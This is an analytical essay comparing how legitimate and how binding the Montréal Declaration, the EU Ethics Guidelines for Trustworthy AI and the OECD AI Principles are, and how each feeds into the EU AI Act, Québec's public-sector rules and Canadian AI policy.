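A process makes a text legitimate if it gives people a reason to accept the result even when they would have written something else. Whether it does depends on who takes part, whether they are representative of the people affected, whether they decide or only advise, and whether the organisers publish their reasons.

A randomly selected citizens' assembly is a useful standard of comparison because it avoids the main weakness of open meetings, which is that they attract people who already care about the subject. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes one from November 2025. The organisers drew 40 people at random from French-speaking Switzerland, aiming to reflect the population's diversity, and also surveyed 734 residents. The assembly produced 20 proposals on topics such as privacy, transparency and human control.

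| Test | Declaration | Guidelines | OECD Principles | Swiss assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Volunteers, students and invited groups; academics as drafters | 52 appointed experts; over 500 commenters | Over 50 experts, then government delegates | 40 residents |
| Representative? | No | Selected for balance of gender, age and origin; half from industry | Only through governments | Yes, as far as 40 people can be |
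| Decide or advise? | Public advised, academics decided | Commenters advised, experts decided | Experts advised, governments decided | Advised |
| What was published | Report on method and workshops | Draft, comments, summary of replies | Experts' deliberations and names | Report with proposals |

None of the three processes was nearly as representative as the Swiss assembly. The EU process did best at publishing reasons, because anyone can compare the draft with the final text and read the group's replies to the comments. The Montréal team also documented its work at length in the Université de Montréal's *Rapport de la Déclaration de Montréal pour un développement responsable* (2018), but a report on workshops doesn't explain why solidarity was added and knowledge removed.

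The assembly has no more power than the others. Its organisers call its report a "compass" for policymakers, who may ignore it. This weakness is common in such bodies but not inevitable. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, an essay collection from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, cites the citizens' assembly in Paris as one that has become a permanent institution. The collection is meant to inform a project on democratic legitimacy for AI that Mila helps to lead, so researchers in Montréal are still working on the problem that the Declaration's drafters faced.

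The EU experts decided the wording of the Guidelines but not what the Commission did next. The Commission welcomed the text within weeks. A year later, two ethicists from the group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts when it wrote its policy paper on AI.

### Who spoke for Québec

One objection to the Montréal consultation is that its participants chose themselves. People who volunteer to discuss AI at a library workshop are probably more interested in it than their neighbours are, and may also have more education. The university's report on the workshops, Université de Montréal (2018), breaks participants down by sex, age, schooling and sector of work. Readers can use this to look for gaps, but the views of people who didn't attend are still missing.

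Dilhac gave parliament three reasons for consulting the public: AI concerns everyone, so everyone must have an opportunity to speak; experts cannot settle moral dilemmas alone in a diverse society; and the public will not trust AI unless it has been part of the conversation. Sessions held in neighbourhood libraries on evenings and weekends provided the opportunity to speak fairly well. None of the three reasons supports Bengio's statement that the Declaration was "forged on the basis of vast consensus". About 500 people discussed scenarios, and the university's summary of the process mentions no vote on the final text.

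The organisers are open to criticism too. Colleret and Gingras (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in Quebec*, mapped the network of people who ran the province's AI institutes or advised governments on AI policy. Bengio had direct links to 77 of the 88 people in it. The rector of the Université de Montréal co-chaired the committee that advised Québec's government. The committee recommended spending 80 million Canadian dollars on Mila over five years, and Colleret and Gingras found that it behaved more like an interest group than an impartial panel.

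Their study is about money and boards. A link in it means only that two people served on the same body, and doesn't show that anyone steered the Declaration. But the university that ran the consultation stood to gain from public confidence in AI. Three of the fourteen people on the Declaration's scientific team held posts at IVADO, a data science institute that the university and two partners had founded with a federal grant of more than $93 million. A fourth ran Facebook's laboratory in Montréal.

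However, most of the team were philosophers, lawyers and other scholars without such posts, and Dilhac told parliament that companies "must stop wanting to write the ethical principles" in place of citizens and experts. The text itself gives mixed evidence of industry influence. An industry lobby is unlikely to have written the clause against monopolies, but it might well have written clause 9.5, which protects the makers of reliable systems from blame.

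### The deleted red lines

Thomas Metzinger's account of the EU group is much harsher than Smuha's. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the task of defining "red lines", things nobody in Europe should ever do with AI. They held workshops and drew up a list that included autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. Industry members then pressed to remove the term, and the final text refers only to "critical concerns".

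Metzinger blames the group's composition. Companies had 23 of the 52 seats, and Klöver and Fanta count 26 if lobby associations are included. Four members were ethicists. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also a member, pointed out that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times, while the group had no academic expert on data protection. Pachl said the head of the lobby association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment, had made sure that "red lines" disappeared.

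Smuha replies that industry could not have imposed its views, because the group worked by consensus and every member was free to dissent. On the most controversial points, such as AGI and beneficence, members often did not divide by stakeholder group. Klöver and Fanta's own reporting supports this for AGI, since the two members who threatened to leave over long-term risks were academics.

But Smuha's examples do not include red lines, the subject of Metzinger's main complaint. Consensus is also a poor defence, because it stops a group from forcing something into a text but makes it easier to keep something out. Even if the members had voted, the 26 from outside industry could not have outvoted the 26 from industry.

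Comparing the public draft with the final Guidelines provides some evidence that doesn't depend on either witness. The public draft already had the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI", so at least that wording predates the consultation. The draft also said that citizens "should never be subject to systematic scoring by government", whereas the final Guidelines allow scoring if there is a clear justification and the measures are proportionate and fair. This change fits Metzinger's account that firm limits became matters for negotiation, although the texts don't show who asked for it.

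Metzinger signed the Guidelines despite his disappointment with them. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called them a compromise of which he was "not proud", but also the best text on the subject in the world. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shares his disappointment but is not an independent source, having helped Metzinger write passages that the group left out.

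### A negotiation among governments

The OECD describes its process as participatory, and its experts came from many sectors, but it mentions no public consultation in its account. Someone without a link to the expert group could have influenced the text only through a government, and only if they knew about the negotiation.

Most of the governments that adopted the OECD text answer to voters, unlike the Montréal academics and the EU experts. Trade unions and civil society groups also had seats in the OECD's expert group, and the OECD published a paper on the group's deliberations. This is a reasonable defence of the experts' part in the process, but a weaker one of the later stages, because voters can hold a government to account only for positions they know about. The background to the Recommendation does not record which government asked for which wording, such as who added "where feasible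 and useful" to the transparency principle in 2024.

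## How binding each document is

All three documents are soft law, but they differ in how far they commit anyone. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), an article on international relations, breaks this question into three parts. Obligation means a rule legally binds the people or states it addresses. Precision means the rule clearly defines what they must do. Delegation means a third party, such as a court or an agency, has authority to interpret and apply the rule.

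Each is a matter of degree, and a text can score high on one and low on another. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East-West agreement on security and human rights, was moderately precise but explicitly not binding. Abbott and colleagues leave compliance out of their definition so that researchers can study whether making a rule more binding improves compliance.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

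The OECD Principles impose the strongest obligation of the three, though it is political, not legal. The OECD Council adopted them as a Recommendation, which the OECD describes as "a political commitment" that Adherents "will do their best" to implement. The Council could have adopted a Decision, which legally binds every member that doesn't abstain. A government that ignores the Recommendation may face questions from other governments, but not a lawsuit. Companies haven't made this commitment, since the Council only "calls on" them to implement the Principles.

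The Guidelines are voluntary. The expert group took sole responsibility for the text and said it should not be regarded as an official position of the European Commission. The Commission welcomed the Guidelines but did not adopt them as its own rules.

Anyone can sign the Montréal Declaration on its website. Signing is a public promise, but the ten principles contain no penalty for breaking it and no named person or body to check whether signatories keep it. People and companies that haven't signed have made no such promise, even though many of the clauses are about them.

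The Guidelines are probably the most precise because they include an assessment list, although it doesn't specify which answers are good enough. The OECD Principles leave AI actors a lot of discretion with phrases such as "appropriate to the context". Some of the Declaration's sub-clauses are easy to check, but nobody could determine whether a company has met its requirement to let the well-being of all sentient beings grow.

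A more precise rule isn't always a stricter one. In an example from Abbott and colleagues, drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour may slow down for a sign that reads "drive slowly" but not for a speed limit of 55. Similarly, a bank that takes a vague principle of fairness seriously might change more than a bank that fills in the assessment list to confirm what it already does.

None of the three texts delegates much authority to a third party. Under the Guidelines, organisations assess themselves. The OECD's digital policy committee has to report to the Council by 2029 and then at least every ten years. This is more than the other two texts provide, but the committee consists of delegates from the governments it reports on, so it is hardly a third party. Where no outsider has authority to interpret a vague norm, the people it is meant to govern usually interpret it themselves. For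 example, a bank that has to give its customers an explanation "where feasible and useful" will decide for itself what is feasible.

### Strong verbs, weak commitments

The Montréal Declaration uses the strongest language of the three documents, including "must", but it carries the weakest commitment because it was written without authority over anyone. Governments formally accepted the OECD AI Principles, which use milder terms such as "should" and "as appropriate".

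This is common in international politics. According to Abbott and colleagues, many texts state seemingly unconditional obligations although the bodies that approved them cannot make law. Declarations of the UN General Assembly are one example. This is probably because governments risk little by agreeing to strong wording when nobody has to answer for it. A government that expects to report on its progress has more reason to ask for an exception.

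The pattern doesn't hold everywhere, and three documents are too few to establish a general rule. In legislation, strict wording and real obligation usually go together. The Declaration also qualifies some of its own demands, requiring a human to take the final decision only "where time and circumstance permit". Still, a reader who used the verbs in these three documents to rank how binding they are would get the order mostly wrong.

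### The OECD definition in binding law

Soft law can become binding over time. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was aspirational, but a binding covenant on civil and political rights later spelled out many of its concepts. Similarly, according to the OECD's report to its Council (2024), the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both adopted the OECD's updated definition of an AI system. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and its convention binds the states that ratify it.

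The AI Act's definition of an AI system is close to the OECD's but not identical. The Act includes autonomy in the definition itself, whereas the OECD says in a separate sentence that systems vary in their autonomy. A company whose software falls outside the Act's definition has no duties under the Act. The most successful part of the Recommendation is therefore a definition that determines which systems the law covers, rather than a principle about how to treat people.

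The OECD principles themselves have mostly been adopted in other soft law. The G20 principles of 2019 extended them to large countries that had not accepted the Recommendation, including China and India, but the G20 leaders only "welcomed" the G20 text. The OECD reports that Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye used its principles in their national strategies, and that Denmark and Ireland included them in guidelines for the public sector. These documents may influence officials, but a national strategy doesn't usually give citizens rights they can enforce.

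### From the Guidelines to the AI Act

The Guidelines have a clearer link to binding duties. Recital 27 of the AI Act names them and summarises their seven requirements, which it calls "non-binding ethical principles". It says that the design and use of AI models should reflect these principles "when possible", and that codes of conduct should draw on them.

A recital creates no duty because it is in the introduction to an EU law, where the legislature explains its reasons. The duties are in the numbered articles. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the Act's 2026 amendment, explains that recitals have no binding force by themselves, but that regulators and judges use them to interpret the articles. A regulator therefore couldn't fine a company for ignoring recital 27. But if they disagreed about what the Act's article on human oversight requires, a court could consult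 the recital, which describes oversight as keeping systems under appropriate human control.

The Guidelines also appear in article 95, which requires the Commission's AI Office and the member states to encourage voluntary codes of conduct, including codes that apply elements of the Guidelines to any AI system. Companies don't have to join these codes.

Most of the Guidelines' requirements have a counterpart in the articles on high-risk systems, which are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and credit, or in regulated products such as medical devices.

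| Requirement in the Guidelines | Closest provisions of the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight (article 14) |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management (9); accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15) |
| Privacy and data governance | Data governance (10); the GDPR still covers personal data |
| Transparency | Record-keeping (12); information for organisations that use the system (13) |
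| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checking data for bias (10); accessibility (16) |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mainly voluntary codes (95) |
| Accountability | Technical documentation (11); quality management (17); conformity assessment (43) |

Recital 27 shows that the legislature had the Guidelines in mind, but the similarity doesn't prove that it copied each duty from them, since product safety law already required risk management and technical documentation. The legislature did the least to make environmental protection binding, leaving it mostly to voluntary codes.

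The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Those for stand-alone systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The bank that scores loan applicants therefore has until December 2027.

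The amendment, which the European Commission had proposed, attributes the delay partly to late technical standards, which would show companies how to comply. This concern is reasonable, since a duty to make a system "robust" is hard to meet or enforce until engineers have agreed on tests. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, another guide to the changes, notes that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force and added two prohibited practices. But until December 2027, much of what the Guidelines ask of the bank remains voluntary, except where other laws, such as the GDPR, already require it.

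### The Declaration in Québec and Ottawa

The Declaration is most likely to have influenced official policy in Québec. The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (2023), which advises the provincial government, described the Declaration as a guide for many actors, with ten principles that companies and public bodies should respect. But it also noted doubts about applying such instruments on a large scale.

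The province then made rules for its own administration. The council had recommended a public register of the AI systems that public bodies use, and in response the Gouvernement du Québec (2024) required these bodies to declare their AI projects. On 27 June 2024 the minister for cybersecurity and digital affairs issued a statement of principles for responsible AI in public bodies. According to the order in the Gazette officielle du Québec (2024), the government can verify compliance under the law on managing public bodies' information resources. This statutory basis and the power to check give the principles more force than the Declaration has.

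A second order replaced the statement in December 2025. The new version, in the Gazette officielle du Québec's *Arrêté numéro 2025-02 du ministre de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (2025), has twelve principles. Several resemble the Declaration's, including those on inclusion and equity, sustainability, responsibility and human autonomy. Others, such as efficiency and digital sovereignty, have no equivalent in the Declaration. The new version also leaves out the Declaration's principles of solidarity and democratic participation.

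Québec's 2025 order does not mention the Montréal Declaration. It adopts the OECD's definition of an AI system, including any later changes, so if the OECD Council revises the definition again, the meaning of "artificial intelligence" in the province's administration will change without a new order. The order describes its twelve principles as containing everything public bodies need to use AI responsibly, which leaves the Declaration no formal role.

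The Québec order holds public bodies entirely responsible for what their AI systems do, even when the systems act autonomously, whereas clause 9.5 of the Declaration excuses the people who developed or used a reliable system as intended. The Declaration may have helped make AI ethics a normal subject for Québec's officials, and the council's description of it supports this. But there is no documentary evidence that the minister's staff took any of the twelve principles from it.

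The link to federal policy is weaker still. The Canadian government proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022, in a larger bill on privacy. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, while it was still before a committee. In June 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a national AI strategy instead. It promises free AI training and legislation on concerns such as surveillance pricing and chatbot safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *New federal AI strategy looks to close 'adoption gap,' build public trust*).

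Canada's AI strategy centres on jobs, sovereignty and wider use of AI, according to Ha (2026) in *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*. None of these is a principle of the Montréal Declaration, so there is little reason to think the strategy is based on it. Canada is, however, formally committed to the OECD Principles, which it accepted in 2019 along with the other OECD members.

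### Adherents and the evidence on compliance

The number of Adherents has grown slowly. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the 36 countries that were then OECD members and six others. By December 2023, 46 countries had adhered, including Egypt, Singapore and Ukraine. The EU brought the total to 47 in May 2024, and the OECD's overview page still gave that number in August 2026.

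That figure is probably out of date. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025), which would bring the total to at least 48. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, and the Principles ask AI actors to respect democratic values throughout a system's life. Its accession suggests that a government can accept the Recommendation without showing that it already meets the Principles.

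The OECD concluded in its 2024 report that Adherents were implementing the Recommendation. Its main evidence is a database of policies that governments report themselves in a twice-yearly survey. In January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, 850 of them from Adherents and the EU. Of the 46 Adherents at the time, 41 had a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017.

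These numbers show government activity, but not that the Recommendation caused it. Many governments would have written an AI strategy anyway, especially after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The report also counts many kinds of activity as implementation, including doctoral scholarships in Australia and Italy. These fit the recommendation on skills but don't show whether a bank explains its refusals.

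In a questionnaire sent to government delegates in December 2023, most Adherents reported benefits, such as a foundation for national policy and closer alignment with other countries. Some found the principles too general to turn into practical measures, or lacked the money and technical knowledge to do so. Several thought that dealing with AI's risks would also require other measures, such as regulation. Some also asked the OECD to set up mechanisms for monitoring and reporting on progress, which suggests they considered the existing ones inadequate. Participation was patchy on at least some questions. Seventeen respondents answered the question about the main opportunities of generative AI, and only seven answered the one about its main risks.

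Since then the OECD (2026) has published an index that measures national AI capabilities and tracks progress in implementing the Recommendation. The index may make countries easier to compare than a list of policies does. But capability doesn't imply compliance, since a country with excellent laboratories can still have careless users of AI.

Both the report and the index measure what countries do, not whether the principles change what developers and companies do. Counting strategies or signatures can't show that either. Researchers would have to compare decisions, such as whether to cancel a harmful product, between similar organisations with and without a commitment to the principles, or within the same organisation before and after it made one.

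### The ethics-washing argument

Critics who speak of "ethics washing" argue that voluntary principles serve to delay regulation. In their view, when a company or government endorses a list of values, the public concludes that someone is dealing with the problem, and pressure for a law fades. Metzinger made this charge against the EU process and blamed industry for removing the red lines from the Guidelines. Critics may mean that principles replace law, or only that they delay and weaken it.

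The EU followed its voluntary principles with binding law. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years after the Guidelines came out, and the legislature adopted it in 2024. Companies that break it risk large fines. The Commission had from the beginning described the Guidelines as a first step, so the Act was not simply a reaction to critics.

The AI Act only partly adopts the red lines that Metzinger wanted. It requires systems such as chatbots to disclose that they are AI. It bans police from using live facial recognition to identify people in public, with exceptions for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. It doesn't cover military systems, so it doesn't restrict autonomous weapons. It prohibits social scoring only when the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to disadvantages in an unrelated part of life. This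 is closer to the final Guidelines than to the draft, which had ruled out all systematic scoring by government.

The weaker version of the argument is therefore harder to dismiss. Qualifications in the voluntary Guidelines resemble those in the Act. But member states and the European Parliament negotiated the Act for three years, and police forces and governments had their own reasons to want exceptions. They might well have obtained them without the Guidelines. The 2026 postponement doesn't settle the matter either, because although it gives companies more time, as the critics would expect, the stated reason was missing standards and not the success of voluntary ethics.

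There is also a good argument for starting with soft law. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, argue that states can agree on it more easily and adjust it while they are still uncertain about a problem. In 2019 few legislators were thinking about chatbots that could write software, so a detailed statute from that year would have needed early revision, as the OECD's definition did. This argument supports starting with voluntary principles, but not avoiding legislation indefinitely.

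Canada fits the critics' account better. It had a celebrated declaration in 2018 and a bill in 2022, but no general AI law by June 2026. Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026) reports that independent experts and the opposition Conservatives called the new strategy "very short on details". In *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*, Riehl (2026) also found little in the strategy on new privacy rules.

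But the order of events doesn't show that the Declaration caused the delay. Critics would need evidence that ministers or companies cited it as a reason to wait. The Declaration would be an awkward excuse, because it calls on politicians, in the passage on its intended readers, to set up a framework quickly. Québec's example also weakens the critics' claim, because its government later made rules that officials can verify. Those rules apply only to public bodies, however, so a private company in Montréal can still treat the Declaration as optional.
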